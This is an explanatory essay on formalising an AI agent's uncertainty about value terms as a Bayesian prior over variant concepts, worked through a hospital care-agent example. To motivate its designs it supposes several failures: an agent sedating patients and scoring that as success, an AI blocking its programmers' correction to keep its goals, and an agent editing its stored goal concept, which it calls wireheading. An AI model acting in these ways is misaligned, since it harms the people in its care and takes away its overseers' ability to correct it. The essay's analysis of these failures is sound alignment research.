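# Can an AI agent's uncertainty about what its value terms mean be formalised as a Bayesian prior over variant concepts?

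## The question and the background it needs

An AI agent is a computer system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Designers can sometimes write the goal as a quantity that the system reads directly, such as the score in a video game. But many goals that people would like to give an agent are expressed in words, such as "keep the patients well cared for" or "treat the applicants fairly". Words and predicates like "well cared for" and "fairly" are called *value terms* when they occur in an agent's goal. An agent has *conceptual uncertainty* when it does not know which concept a value term expresses. It may then have every fact about a patient and still be unable to tell whether "well cared for" applies.

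One proposal is to treat an agent's uncertainty about what a value term means in the same way as uncertainty about facts. Small changes to the agent's current definition of the term, such as dropping or adding a condition, produce altered versions ("mutated concepts", or *variants*). Each variant is a hypothesis about what the term refers to, with a probability that is updated on evidence by Bayes' rule. The question is whether this is a sound formalisation.

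### A care agent and five candidate concepts

Suppose a hospital runs a care agent whose goal is to keep patients well cared for. Its current concept, v0, has two conditions: the patient is symptom-free (S) and alert (A). A *mutation* is one elementary alteration of a definition, and four mutations of v0 produce four rivals:

- v1 = S, which drops "alert"
- v2 = A, which drops "symptom-free"
- v3 = S or A, which changes the connective
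- v4 = S and A and C, which adds the condition that the patient has agreed to the treatment (C)

The five concepts agree about some patients and disagree about others.

| Patient | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 | v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No symptoms, alert, has agreed | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No symptoms, alert, has not agreed | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| No symptoms, sedated | no | yes | no | yes | no |
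| In pain, alert | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| In pain, drowsy | no | no | no | no | no |

Suppose a patient is awake and in pain, and a drug stops the pain by putting the patient to sleep. After the injection S holds and A does not, so the patient satisfies v1 and v3 and fails v0, v2 and v4. An agent that acted on v1 with full confidence would have reason to sedate the whole ward, and would count the result as a complete success. The patient already satisfied v3 while awake and in pain, so an agent acting on v3 gains nothing by sedating the patient or by treating the pain in any other way. The danger with v0 is less visible. An agent acting on v0 can treat people against their will and count every one of them as a success, which only v4 rules out.

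The *extension* of a concept is the set of cases to which it applies. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight kinds of patient, of which v0 covers two, v1 and v2 four each, v3 six and v4 one. Different definitions can have the same extension, as "S and A" and "neither lacking S nor lacking A" do. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) applies a similar distinction from linguistics and logic, between the form of a representation and its meaning, to goals in general. The distinction matters for the proposal because mutation works on the definition, while what happens to the patient depends on the extension.

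Two concepts with different extensions can also be impossible to tell apart in practice. If every patient on the ward has agreed to treatment, v0 and v4 pick out the same people, so watching that ward cannot distinguish them. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) illustrates the problem with a mouse that runs after a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be this cheese or any cheese, and it could be to eat the cheese now or to claim it now and eat it later. In general, the problem is to tell a system directed at a goal of *n* propositions from one directed at the same *n* and one more, which the paper calls highly non-trivial without precise definitions of the goals. Telling v0 from v4 is the case where *n* = 2.

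The five variants are cruder than the concepts people use. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015), in *Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought*, treat concepts as elements of knowledge that people combine and recombine to describe situations, and stress that the resulting knowledge is graded. Alertness also comes in degrees, but the variants treat it as a strict yes or no to keep the arithmetic short.

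### Utility functions and Bayes' rule

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible course of events, with higher numbers for better ones. In the standard picture, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) sets out, the agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities. Coherence theorems support this picture by showing that an agent whose preferences satisfy four axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expectation of some utility function. The theorems don't determine what that function values, so an agent that counts sedated patients as well cared for can satisfy the axioms as easily as one that does not.

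The simplest utility function for the care agent gives 1 for each patient to whom "well cared for" applies and 0 for each of the others. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) gives a similar example, "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and notes that the agent has to recognise both John Smith and his health before it can use the function. The specification may fail to match any variable in the agent's learned model of the world. Writing a goal as a utility function therefore does not remove the need to interpret the value term, which is still part of the function's definition.

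Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, and the *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence, is the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of these products over all hypotheses.

Say the care agent starts with a prior of 0.6 on v0 and 0.1 on each rival. A nurse looks at a sedated patient without symptoms and remarks that this patient is not well cared for. Assume that nurses apply the correct concept nine times in ten. The likelihood of the remark is then 0.9 under v0, v2 and v4, which exclude the patient, and 0.1 under v1 and v3, which include the patient. For v1 the calculation runs:

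$$P(v_1 \mid \text{remark}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.01}{0.74} \approx 0.014$$

The posterior of v3 is the same. The posterior of v0 rises to about 0.73, and those of v2 and v4 rise to about 0.12 each. The ratios of v2 and v4 to v0 are unchanged because the remark was equally likely under all three.

The shift changes what the agent should do for the patient who is awake and in pain. Before the remark, the probability that "well cared for" would apply was 0.2 if the agent sedated the patient (v1 and v3) and also 0.2 if it did nothing (v2 and v3), so the two options had equal expected utility. After the remark, the probabilities are about 0.03 and 0.14, which makes sedation the worse option. A painkiller that leaves the patient awake does far better than either, with a probability of about 0.88 if the patient has not agreed to it and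 1 if the patient has. Much of the proposal's appeal is that this difference gives the uncertain agent a reason to ask the patient first, whereas an agent certain of v0 would see no difference between the two cases.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea that an agent might be uncertain about its own goal predates the mutation version of that idea. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2001 design, external reference semantics, treated the content of a goal as a set of hypotheses about something outside the agent.

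Ten years later, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) described how a goal can fail even when its designers wrote exactly what they meant. An agent's *ontology* is the set of objects, states and properties in its model of the world, and a utility function defined over the states of one ontology may have no meaning in the ontology that replaces it. De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which is determined by the movement of atoms. If the agent's model is replaced with one based on quantum physics, the new model may not contain atoms.

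The method of weighting goals by confidence comes from a different line of work. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, objected to agents that maximise a reward signal, because their goal is the reward, which does not match what people want. He proposed "value learners", agents that learn and maximise an initially unknown utility function. Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014). Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, illustrates Bostrom's version with an agent that is 3 per cent confident in one utility function and 17 per cent in another, and acts on the weighted average.

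In both designs the hypotheses are whole utility functions, and someone has to choose which ones to include. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on value learning, suggests further research on what kind of prior over what kind of value functions such an agent should have. One possible answer is mutation, which starts with the agent's present definition of the value term and uses close variants of it as the hypotheses.

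No published work appears to set out a prior over mutated concepts in full, so building one means combining work done for other purposes. Goodman and his co-authors give a psychological account of how concepts can be both compositional and uncertain. Stuart Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, discussed in the AI safety research podcast AXRP's episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), concerns how to extend a concept sensibly when circumstances change, such as "mass" once the world turns out to obey special relativity, or "hot dog" on meeting a new combination of sausage and bread. His work is relevant to where the variants should come from.

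*Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026) addresses a practical counterpart in robotics, in which a robot receives a vague instruction in an unknown environment. The paper uses "semantic uncertainty" to mean not knowing which objects matter for the task and what would count as success. Ideally, the robot holds a joint belief over the current state and the set of states that would fulfil the instruction, and updates both parts as observations arrive. In the vocabulary of the care example, the belief about which states fulfil the instruction is a belief over extensions, and it does not involve definitions or their mutations.

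### The three parts of the question

Someone who has to build or judge a prior over variants faces three questions:

1. Is the uncertainty of a kind that takes probabilities at all?
2. Is there a principled prior over mutations, or does any such prior merely record how someone happened to write the definition?
3. How should evidence change the probabilities?

A probability has to be about a claim that can be true or false. When a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1, it later either rains or doesn't. If nothing makes v4 correct rather than v0, the 0.1 on v4 is just a weight that somebody chose, not a probability, even though the five weights add up to one.

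*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) separates epistemic uncertainty, which concerns the state of the world, from axiological uncertainty, which concerns the nature and scope of one's own values. For epistemic uncertainty, I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, under broad conditions, free evidence cannot lower an agent's expected utility. No analogous result covered axiological uncertainty, and the 2025 paper proves a theorem for agents that refine their values before they act. It maintains that refining one's values does not reduce to learning facts.

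If "well cared for" in the care agent's goal refers to something fixed outside the agent, such as what the hospital had in mind, then asking the nurse is ordinary evidence-gathering and Good's guarantee covers it. If the agent is in effect deciding what to value, the guarantee does not obviously apply, and the designers need some other argument for letting the agent revise its goal at all. The value-refinement theorem does not supply that argument as it stands, because it concerns an agent's own values rather than what someone else's words refer to.

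Some positions fall between assigning a probability and assigning none. In *A Logic of Uncertain Interpretation*, Bjorndahl (2025) objects that most accounts of belief revision take it as settled what the agent has learned, although people often do not know how to interpret what they hear, as with the nurse's remark. He models supported belief as a Dempster–Shafer belief function, which is weaker than a probability because the degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation may add up to less than one. If that is the right model for value terms, a single figure of 0.12 for v4 is more exact than the evidence warrants.

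Even if probabilities are appropriate here, choosing the prior is difficult. The figures 0.6 and 0.1 were arbitrary, and the list of variants was nearly so. The three conditions distinguish eight kinds of patient, which can be sorted into two groups in 2⁸ = 256 ways, each giving a different extension. The care agent considers five of these, and which five depends on the wording of v0. If the programmer had used a single ready-made predicate for "awake and free of symptoms", dropping a condition could not have produced v1 or v2. A general rule such as "shorter definitions are more probable" does not obviously help, since it would favour v1, which is shorter than v0 but permits sedation.

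The update in the nurse calculation depended mostly on the assumption that nurses apply the correct concept nine times in ten. A nurse might instead be reporting hospital policy, or using a private concept that matches none of the five. Dewey's definition has the same dependence, because his value learners can learn an unknown utility function only if their designers specify what counts as evidence about it. Probability theory doesn't specify this, and two teams with the same prior but different views of what a nurse's remark is evidence for will end up with different agents.

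A Bayesian prior over variant concepts can also require too much computation. *Math for AI safety* considers it a serious drawback that the classical picture assumes unlimited computation, with exact Bayesian updates and a maximisation over exponentially many courses of events. The robotics work reports that even its belief about goals and surroundings is intractable to maintain exactly. Five variants are manageable, as are the 256 possible extensions that three yes-or-no conditions allow. But five conditions allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, and a serviceable definition of good care would need more than five.

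## Sorting the uncertainty: facts, logic, concepts, vagueness and morals

A care agent may be unsure what to do for a patient for several unrelated reasons, only some of which concern what "well cared for" means. Regan, Colyvan and Burgman (2002), in *A taxonomy and treatment of uncertainty for ecology and conservation biology*, divide uncertainty into uncertainty about determinate facts and uncertainty about language. An agent with a value term in its goal needs a finer division, because only some doubts about language have an answer that somebody could give.

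A workable way to classify a doubt is to ask what would remove it. The order of the questions below matters, because each assumes that the agent already has whatever the earlier ones could supply.

1. Would examining the patient or the ward remove the doubt? If so, it is a doubt about facts.
2. Given all the facts, would more calculation remove it? If so, it is a doubt about logic.
3. Given the calculation too, could the people who set the goal remove it by saying what they meant? If so, it is a doubt about the concept.
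4. If they couldn't, is the reason that nothing they meant draws a line through this case? If so, the term is vague here.
5. If someone drew the line by decree, would a doubt about what to do remain? If so, it is a moral doubt.

| Doubt | What would remove it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Is the patient symptom-free? | Examining the patient | Fact |
| Does this dosing plan stay under 4 g in every 24-hour period? | Checking the plan against the rule | Logic |
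| Does "well cared for" require agreement to treatment? | The hospital saying what it meant | Concept |
| Is a drowsy patient alert? | Nothing short of a new rule | Vagueness |
| Should the patient's interest outweigh the family's? | A moral argument, if anything | Morals |

The agent already has both the dosing plan and the rule, so no observation will help it, and it has to check every 24-hour period. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses Alexei, a video-game player who can hold the entire game in his mind, to illustrate the contrast. Alexei can be unsure which game he is playing, but not what follows from a given game's rules. A real agent can be unsure of both. Logical induction, which assigns probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted, is meant for the second kind of uncertainty.

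Uncertainty about concepts is harder to distinguish from vagueness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a speaker can say which sense of an ambiguous word they meant without departing from literal usage, but they cannot settle a borderline case of a vague word that way. A hospital that had consent in mind can say so, and it would be reporting something that was already true. If the same hospital is asked how many seconds an alert patient may take to answer a question, it probably has nothing to report. It can choose ten seconds, but that is a new instruction, so the agent should replace its concept of alertness rather than raise the probability of a hypothesis about the old one.

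The wording of a doubt does not show what kind of doubt it is. "Is this drowsy patient alert?" may be a question of fact if the nurse is looking from the doorway and a simple test would settle it. The encyclopedia calls something an "absolute borderline case" only if no possible method of inquiry could settle it. The question about agreement can also be vague. In a 1902 definition quoted in the encyclopedia, Charles Sanders Peirce calls a proposition vague when it is intrinsically uncertain whether the speaker, had he considered some possible state of things, would have regarded it as excluded or allowed. Suppose the hospital never thought about patients who refuse treatment, and its answer would have depended on how someone put the question. Then the choice between v0 and v4 is vague, as the question about the drowsy patient can be.

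Even a perfect definition would not remove the moral doubt. A sedated patient's family may want the patient woken to say goodbye, even though this would cause some pain. If the hospital had defined "well cared for" completely, its staff might still not know whether to wake the patient.

Classing the doubt matters even when the resulting numbers are equal. If the agent's doubts about facts and about the concept are independent, the probability that "well cared for" applies to patient *x* is

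$$P(W(x)) = \sum_i \sum_s P(v_i)\,P(x \text{ is in state } s)\,[s \in v_i]$$

where the bracket is 1 if variant *v*ᵢ includes state *s* and 0 if it does not. Take a ward of 100 patients, each with a probability of 0.5. Suppose the agent is sure of v1 and only unsure, patient by patient, who is free of symptoms. Provided the patients' conditions are independent, the number well cared for is then almost certainly between 35 and 65. Now suppose instead that all 100 are symptom-free and alert, that none has agreed to treatment, and that the agent is evenly split between v0 and v4. The number is then either 100 or 0. The expected number is 50 in both wards, but a mistake about the concept repeats itself on every patient. It is also cheaper to remove, since one answer from the hospital settles all 100 cases.

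### Whether vagueness is a kind of uncertainty

Suppose the ward measures alertness by how long a patient takes to answer a spoken question. A patient who answers in one second is alert. Adding a tenth of a second never seems to stop a patient from counting as alert, but 6,000 such increments lead to a patient who takes ten minutes. This is the sorites paradox, and theories of vagueness differ over which part of the reasoning to reject.

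A designer can treat the vagueness as uncertainty by splitting "alert" into sharp versions, such as "answers within 5 seconds", "within 10" and "within 20", and giving each a probability of 1/3. A drowsy patient who takes 8 seconds to answer is then alert with probability 2/3. Whether that figure is a probability of anything depends on the theory of vagueness.

The handbook chapter *Vagueness* describes *epistemicism* as the view that vagueness is primarily a matter of our ignorance of the sharp boundaries of our terms. On this view, there is an exact response time beyond which a patient is no longer alert, but nobody knows what it is. Timothy Williamson, who defended epistemicism in 1994, explains this ignorance by a margin for error: someone can know that a patient who responds in eight seconds is alert only if a slightly slower patient would also be alert. Otherwise the judgement would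 be right only by luck. If epistemicism is right, the agent can legitimately hold a prior over cut-offs, but no amount of evidence will identify the true one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a betting argument for epistemicism. Someone who bets against every candidate for the boundary must lose one bet, and so ought to give each candidate some small probability. But the argument assumes that the change happens at a single point, which is the claim in dispute. Hartry Field denies that a rational person can fear having just passed the threshold of old age. If he is right, people do not treat such thresholds as unknown facts, and an agent that did would be modelling something its users don't believe in.

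Most people find it more natural to say that nobody ever set an exact boundary. Varzi (2003) observes in *Vagueness* that neither our concept of baldness nor our linguistic practices specify an exact number of hairs. *Supervaluationism* builds on this idea a logic in which a vague sentence is true if it is true under every acceptable way of making its terms precise, false if it is false under every one, and otherwise neither. Fine, in *Vagueness Truth Logic*, ascribes this "truth-value gap" to vague sentences. David Lewis described the underlying situation as hyper-ambiguity, in which there are many closely similar precise concepts instead of one vague one, and speakers have never chosen among them.

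This theory is compatible with the set of variants but undermines the prior over it. The three cut-offs are now acceptable sharpenings of "alert", and none is the correct one, so 2/3 is only the share of listed cut-offs that count the eight-second patient as alert. Adding a cut-off of six seconds would lower that share to a half, although the patient is no different. The agent can still check whether all the cut-offs agree. A patient who answers in two seconds is alert under every cut-off, and one who takes a minute is alert under none. For the eight-second patient, the agent can report that it is indeterminate whether the term applies.

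Philosophers disagree about what a thinker who knows all this should believe. According to Andrew Bacon, Field holds that someone certain that a claim is borderline should have zero credence (degree of belief) in the claim and zero in its negation. The two credences then add up to less than one, which the belief functions Bjorndahl uses for uncertain interpretation also allow. Bacon rejects Field's view. *Vagueness and imprecise credence* applies supervaluationism to the word "credence" itself, as an alternative to representing a thinker by a set of probability functions. Neither supervaluationism about "credence" nor a set of probability functions would give the care agent a single defensible number for the drowsy patient.

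*Degree theories* give "the drowsy patient is alert" a truth-value between 0 and 1. These values look like probabilities but commonly combine by different rules. A conjunction is as true as its least true part, and a disjunction is as true as its truest part. The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose one drug leaves a patient rather drowsy and with a faint ache, so "symptom-free" and "alert" each get 0.5. A second drug removes the ache but makes the patient drowsier, so the values are 1 and 0.4. Under v0, which requires both, a degree theorist scores the first drug at 0.5 and the second at 0.4, so the agent picks the first. If the figures are independent probabilities, they are multiplied to give 0.25 and 0.4, and the agent picks the second.

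Stephen Schiffer holds that confidence in vague matters also does not follow the classical probability calculus. He thinks that if Ned is borderline old and borderline bald, we should be as confident that he is both as we are of each claim separately. But adding a precise claim, such as that Ned has an even number of hairs, should lower our confidence. An agent whose goal mixes vague conditions with uncertain measurements would need both rules and a way to tell when each applies.

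Nicholas Smith identifies a degree of belief with an expected degree of truth. If a patient is equally likely to respond in six seconds or ten, and "alert" is true to degree 0.7 at six and 0.3 at ten, the degree of belief that the patient is alert is 0.5. Rosanna Keefe objects that two people who both know the patient's response time may still differ in how inclined they are to call the patient alert, whereas Smith's formula assigns them the same degree of belief. She also doubts that action follows degrees smoothly, since a person who wants coffee may have no desire for something halfway between coffee and tea. A hospital might likewise see little value in a half-alert patient. In *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017), Keefe concludes that we shouldn't expect a theory of vagueness to yield a detailed, uniform account of degrees of belief.

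Cox's theorem, which might be used to defend probabilities, states that under certain assumptions any measure of belief has the same structure as a probability. *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* examines the theorem's logical assumptions and finds that they do not support the claim that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. Mark Colyvan goes further in a 2008 passage quoted in Fourcultures' *Being Vague about Risk Assessment*. He holds that classical logic cannot be adequately defended where predicates are vague, so such domains require non-probabilistic methods. That conclusion does not quite follow, because Weatherson's *From Classical to Intuitionistic Probability* defines a class of probability functions for any given logic, and classical Bayesianism is the version for classical logic. A designer who gives up "the patient is either alert or not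 alert" can therefore keep something recognisably Bayesian, though the calculation with the nurse would have to change.

The dispute is still open. Williams (2025), in *A puzzle about fuzzy boundaries*, presents a puzzle by Crispin Wright that bears directly on the test of asking what would remove a doubt. Williams is unsure whether writing a blog post counts as procrastinating. If it does, a psychologist in ideal conditions could plausibly know that. But if nobody could know in a borderline case, it seems to follow that he isn't procrastinating, even though borderline cases were supposed to have no verdict.

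### Armstrong's fuzziness

Stuart Armstrong encountered the same problem while designing goals for AI systems. *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (Armstrong 2019) considers a system that obeys each prohibition to the letter and otherwise does what it would have done anyway. For example, a robot told not to run over a baby on its way to a flag crushes the vases instead. Armstrong proposes giving the system both the designers' best guess at the goal and their uncertainty about it. The robot would then treat the baby as an example of things worth sparing and expect some unlabelled objects to matter too.

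The remedy resembles a prior over variants, but Armstrong changed his description of it when Wei Dai questioned him. He replied that what he had called uncertainty might better be called the fuzziness of a concept, and that it would remain even for someone who knew everything about the universe, logic and human brains. Answering the first three of the five questions would therefore not remove it. Armstrong added that an AI drawing a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable worlds constructs its own concepts from human examples, and that the work of making those boundaries good is not well described in any Bayesian framework.

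His follow-up, *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*, imagines a person who has never thought about population ethics, which concerns the value of creating more or fewer people. A hundred reasonable simulations introduce the person to the subject in slightly different ways. The person endorses total utilitarianism (maximise the sum of welfare) in 45 of them, average utilitarianism (maximise the mean) in 15, and a compromise in 40. The example assumes that everything about the person's potential opinions is already known. Armstrong considers it valid to round the result to the total view, combine the three views in the proportions 45:15:40, give them equal weight, or use a rule that guards against doing badly by any of them. A mixture looks exactly like the utility function of an uncertain agent, except that no further information will change its weights.

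The thought experiment shows convincingly that weights can remain after all the evidence is in. It is less convincing as proof that vagueness would remain even with complete knowledge, because someone had to decide which simulations were reasonable. A person who thinks there is one correct way to reflect on population ethics would say that the 45, 15 and 40 measure the quality of the introductions. In a Bayesian framework, a designer can put a prior over boundaries and update it on labelled examples, but the resulting 0.45 is not the probability that the person believes in total utilitarianism.

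Dai's main objection was that a system that keeps its fuzziness for ever will use resources on values that people might have held but don't, and over a long future the waste could be enormous. Armstrong accepted a known loss to avoid the likely failure of maximising a wrong goal. They differ partly over whether there is a fact about our real values that the system could miss. If there is, Dai is right to call the leftover mixture a waste; otherwise, the mixture is one permissible way of settling what nobody had decided.

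### Ngo, Wentworth and Demski on fuzzy truth

In an essay on why he is not a Bayesian, Richard Ngo makes a similar complaint about beliefs in general. He argues that statements in natural language are usually true to some extent rather than simply true or false. Some use vague words, such as "large", and some are approximate, such as the claim that a shop is 500 metres away. Others depend on context, as when the claim that there is water in the refrigerator is true only if the water in an aubergine's cells counts. Still others verge on nonsense. Ngo would rather grade whole models by how close they are to the truth. A spherical model of the Earth is closer than a flat one, even though mountains make it inexact.

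Ngo admits that nobody has a satisfactory definition of degrees of truth. He reserves Bayesianism for the special case where people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses and exactly one is completely true. The care agent's five variants meet that condition only if one of them happens to match the hospital's intention exactly.

John Wentworth replied that Bayesian models can already do this. The meaning of a statement can be a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent can't observe directly but infers from things it can, such as the sentence, the conversation and the speaker's account of what was meant. Fuzzy categories can be modelled as clusters of similar cases, using standard statistical models. Another participant objected that such clusters match human categories only if the modeller chooses the features by listening to how people talk, so the model copies the category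 from people rather than deriving it.

Ngo gave the counterexample of a friend who predicts that humanity will be "extinct" in 100 years but has never considered uploaded minds or genetically engineered descendants. Ngo said there is no fact about whether the prediction covers them. Wentworth answered that the latent variable may stay uncertain even after the agent knows the entire physical state of the world, including the friend's brain. He said nothing would resolve the remaining uncertainty, and compared it to temperature. In the standard model of an ideal gas, a Bayesian who knows the velocity of every particle is still slightly uncertain about the temperature.

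The comparison works well for prediction but less well for goals. With *N* particles, the spread is roughly √(2/(3*N*)) of the temperature, or about one part in a hundred billion for 10²² particles, which is too small to matter. The leftover doubt about "extinct", or about the drowsy patient, may be as large as one half. An agent that maximises expected utility would use that half as a weight when deciding whom to sedate, and by Wentworth's own account no evidence could correct it.

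Abram Demski defended fuzzy logic on other grounds. An agent that uses one language both to think and to assess the truth of its own thoughts runs into Tarski's undefinability theorem, the formal counterpart of the liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). One solution, due to Łukasiewicz, lets truth-values range from 0 to 1 and gives the liar sentence the value 1/2. Truth-functions must then be continuous, so no predicate in the language can distinguish complete truth from lesser degrees of truth. None of the care agent's five variants mentions truth, so the problem does not affect them. It could arise for an agent whose goal contains a term such as "honest", if the agent has to apply that term to its own statements about its honesty.

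### What a prior over variants can carry

The doubt about whether "well cared for" requires agreement belongs in a prior over variants, provided that what the hospital meant by the phrase settles the question. Doubts about symptoms belong in a separate distribution over the patient's state. Doubts about the dosing plan belong in neither, because the agent should resolve them by calculating. If it treated them as doubts about which rule the hospital intended, it would keep asking the hospital questions instead.

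Vagueness does the most damage when it enters the prior unnoticed. Suppose 20 nurses know that a patient took eight seconds to answer, and each is as likely to call the patient alert as not. The agent starts evenly split between cut-offs of 5 and 10 seconds and assumes, as before, that nurses are right nine times in ten. Each answer therefore multiplies or divides the odds by 9. If 12 nurses say "alert" and 8 say "not alert", the odds become 9⁴, or 6,561, to 1. A split at least that uneven, either way, occurs about half the time. The agent is then more than 99.98 per cent sure of a boundary that doesn't exist, and another 20 nurses could make it equally sure of a different one. A simple test is to run the update on two separate groups of nurses. If the agent becomes nearly certain of a different cut-off each time, that is a sign that it is treating vagueness, or some other fault in its model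 of the nurses, as evidence.

A smooth curve models the nurses' judgements better than a sharp step between "applies" and "does not apply". Émile Borel proposed this change in 1907, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. With the curve, the care agent would learn that half the nurses call an eight-second patient alert. This is a fact about usage, and only the number of nurses limits how certain the agent can become of it. The designers still have to decide whether the agent should treat the patient as alert. They might give each variant a borderline zone and a rule for cases inside it, such as giving no sedative without asking a doctor. The zone's edges will also be vague, but their exact position matters less if the rule errs towards asking.

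Moral doubts fit a prior over variants badly for a different reason. An agent that treated "should the family's wishes count?" as a question about the meaning of "well cared for" would look for the answer in how the hospital uses the phrase. It might find one there, but it would be mistaking the hospital's habits for an ethical argument. Assigning probabilities to moral theories also raises problems of comparison between the theories, which don't arise when assigning probabilities to meanings.

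None of the five questions covers uncertainty about whether the designers set up the variants and the updating rule correctly. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which is about building an AI that lets its programmers correct it, describes this possible error as something that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". An agent that assigns perfectly consistent probabilities to v0 through v4 can still need someone outside the calculation who can stop it.

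## Deciding what would make a variant correct

The 0.12 that the care agent assigns to v4 is a probability only if something, called the *target*, makes v4 right or wrong. The likelihoods also depend on the target. A nurse's remark is strong evidence about how nurses use "well cared for", but much weaker evidence about what the hospital's board had in mind when it bought the agent. A designer who has chosen a prior but no target therefore cannot apply Bayes' rule.

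*Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) similarly argues that a benchmark for machine ethics needs correct answers to score against, and that moral questions have none if moral realism (the view that moral properties exist) is false. The care agent is better placed, because there can be a fact about what a hospital meant by a phrase even if there are no moral facts. But the target can't be the agent's present goal, because an agent that judged v0 by v0 would always find it correct. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) observes that, to stop an AI from interpreting value words in terms of its own goal, we have to supply a meaning that does not depend on that goal.

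### External reference semantics

Yudkowsky's 2001 design in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* makes the target part of the goal. In his opening example, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI concludes that it should turn the universe into copies of the programmer. It has no reason to let him correct this goal, since a correction would mean fewer copies. Also giving the AI the goal of making the programmer satisfied with its goals doesn't help, because rewiring his brain would satisfy him more. An AI with external reference semantics starts from the same bad interpretation, but it treats it as possibly wrong and takes a few seconds to check.

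An AI that is certain of its goals resists correction because it judges any change by those goals. Suppose it has three goals and its programmers want to delete one. It predicts that its future self will achieve all three if it stays as it is, but only two if it accepts the change. Achieving three is better by its present goals, so it blocks the change.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways in which an agent might think of its goal. For the care agent, they are:

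1. **The stored concept.** "I am trying to satisfy whatever concept my memory holds under 'well cared for'."
2. **The description.** "I am trying to make patients symptom-free and alert."
3. **The external referent.** "I am trying to achieve the thing outside me that 'symptom-free and alert' approximately describes."

An agent that aims at the stored concept can succeed by editing its memory. If it replaces v0 with "has a pulse", almost every patient satisfies the stored concept. Yudkowsky calls this wireheading, because the agent has replaced success with an indicator of success. Aiming at the description prevents this, since having a pulse doesn't make a patient symptom-free and alert. But it also makes v0 correct by definition, so the agent will resist a hospital that tries to add a consent condition. Only an agent that aims at the external referent can consider that v0 might be wrong.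 It distinguishes the referent from the data about it and from its current best description of it.

The agent still has to use that description to judge possible futures. In Yudkowsky's example, a future has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the description, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being correct. He concludes that the future has an 81 per cent chance of meeting the referent. Strictly, 81 per cent is a minimum, because a future can also meet the referent when the description is wrong. The agent can calculate this additional probability from the variants. After the nurse's remark, v0 had a probability of about 0.73, but the probability that "well cared for" applied to an unwilling patient whose painkiller left them awake was about 0.88. The difference came from v1, v2 and v3, under which that patient is also well cared for.

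Yudkowsky warns that attaching numbers to goals does not achieve any of this. A designer could give each goal a number, pass the numbers to subgoals, adjust them from time to time, and let the system foresee the adjustments. In isolation, such a system is equivalent to one with several goals of different strengths. He writes, "Calling this quantitative strength a 'probability' doesn't make it one." He expects that, without very careful definition, the real goal will be whatever events adjust the numbers. If pressing a button on the ward raises the weight of v1, and nothing in the agent's model connects the button to what the hospital meant, then the button defines good care for the agent.

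The difference also affects why the agent would want to learn. None of the five variants gives the agent a reason to find out whether that variant is correct. Yudkowsky argues that the reason must come from the unknown referent itself, which a better-informed agent is more likely to achieve. He suggests two ways for an agent to reach this conclusion. It can consider each variant in turn and reason that, if that variant is correct, it has, say, a 90 per cent chance of acting on it after asking and a 50 per cent chance otherwise. Or it can reason abstractly that asking will help whatever the phrase refers to. The first method needs only a list of variants, but the second also covers the case where the correct concept isn't on the list, which is quite likely with only five variants.

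He adds that the uncertainty cancels out in most choices, because it discounts all the options equally, but that it matters when an option would cut the agent off from further information. This is true of a single description with a confidence attached. With rival variants, the uncertainty can also matter in an everyday choice, as it did between sedating the patient and giving a painkiller, because the variants rank the options differently.

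### Bostrom's value criterion

Bostrom's value learner puts the target into a formula. As Petersen writes it, the agent estimates the utility of a possible world *w* as

$$\hat{U}(w) = \sum_{U} U(w)\,P(\nu(U) \mid w)$$

where *U* ranges over the candidate utility functions and ν(*U*) is the claim that *U* meets the *value criterion*, which is a condition that picks out the correct utility function. The agent then averages this estimate over the worlds it might be in or bring about. Bostrom's own example of a criterion is to maximise the realisation of the values described in a certain envelope. The agent doesn't know what the envelope contains, but the contents are already fixed.

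Suppose the hospital has locked its project brief in a safe and the criterion is "the concept in the brief". The agent assigns probability 0.3 to the brief containing v4 and 0.7 to it containing v0. For a symptom-free, alert patient who has not agreed to treatment, the estimated utility is 0 in worlds where the brief contains v4 and 1 in the others, so the expected utility is 0.7. Reading the brief would change it to 0 or 1. The agent is uncertain only about which world it is in. If P(ν(v4) | *w*) were still 0.5 when *w* specified the brief and everything its writers ever thought, the remaining uncertainty would be vagueness.

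The criterion need not mention a document. *Superintelligence 21* lists three others that Bostrom discusses:

- Yudkowsky's criterion is the thing that people's words are about when they talk about "F".
- Bostrom's "Hail Mary" criterion is whatever another AI elsewhere in the universe values.
- Paul Christiano's criterion is what a particular virtual human would report as his values if he had a large amount of computing power and could copy himself. The virtual human is the simplest system that matches detailed data about a real one.

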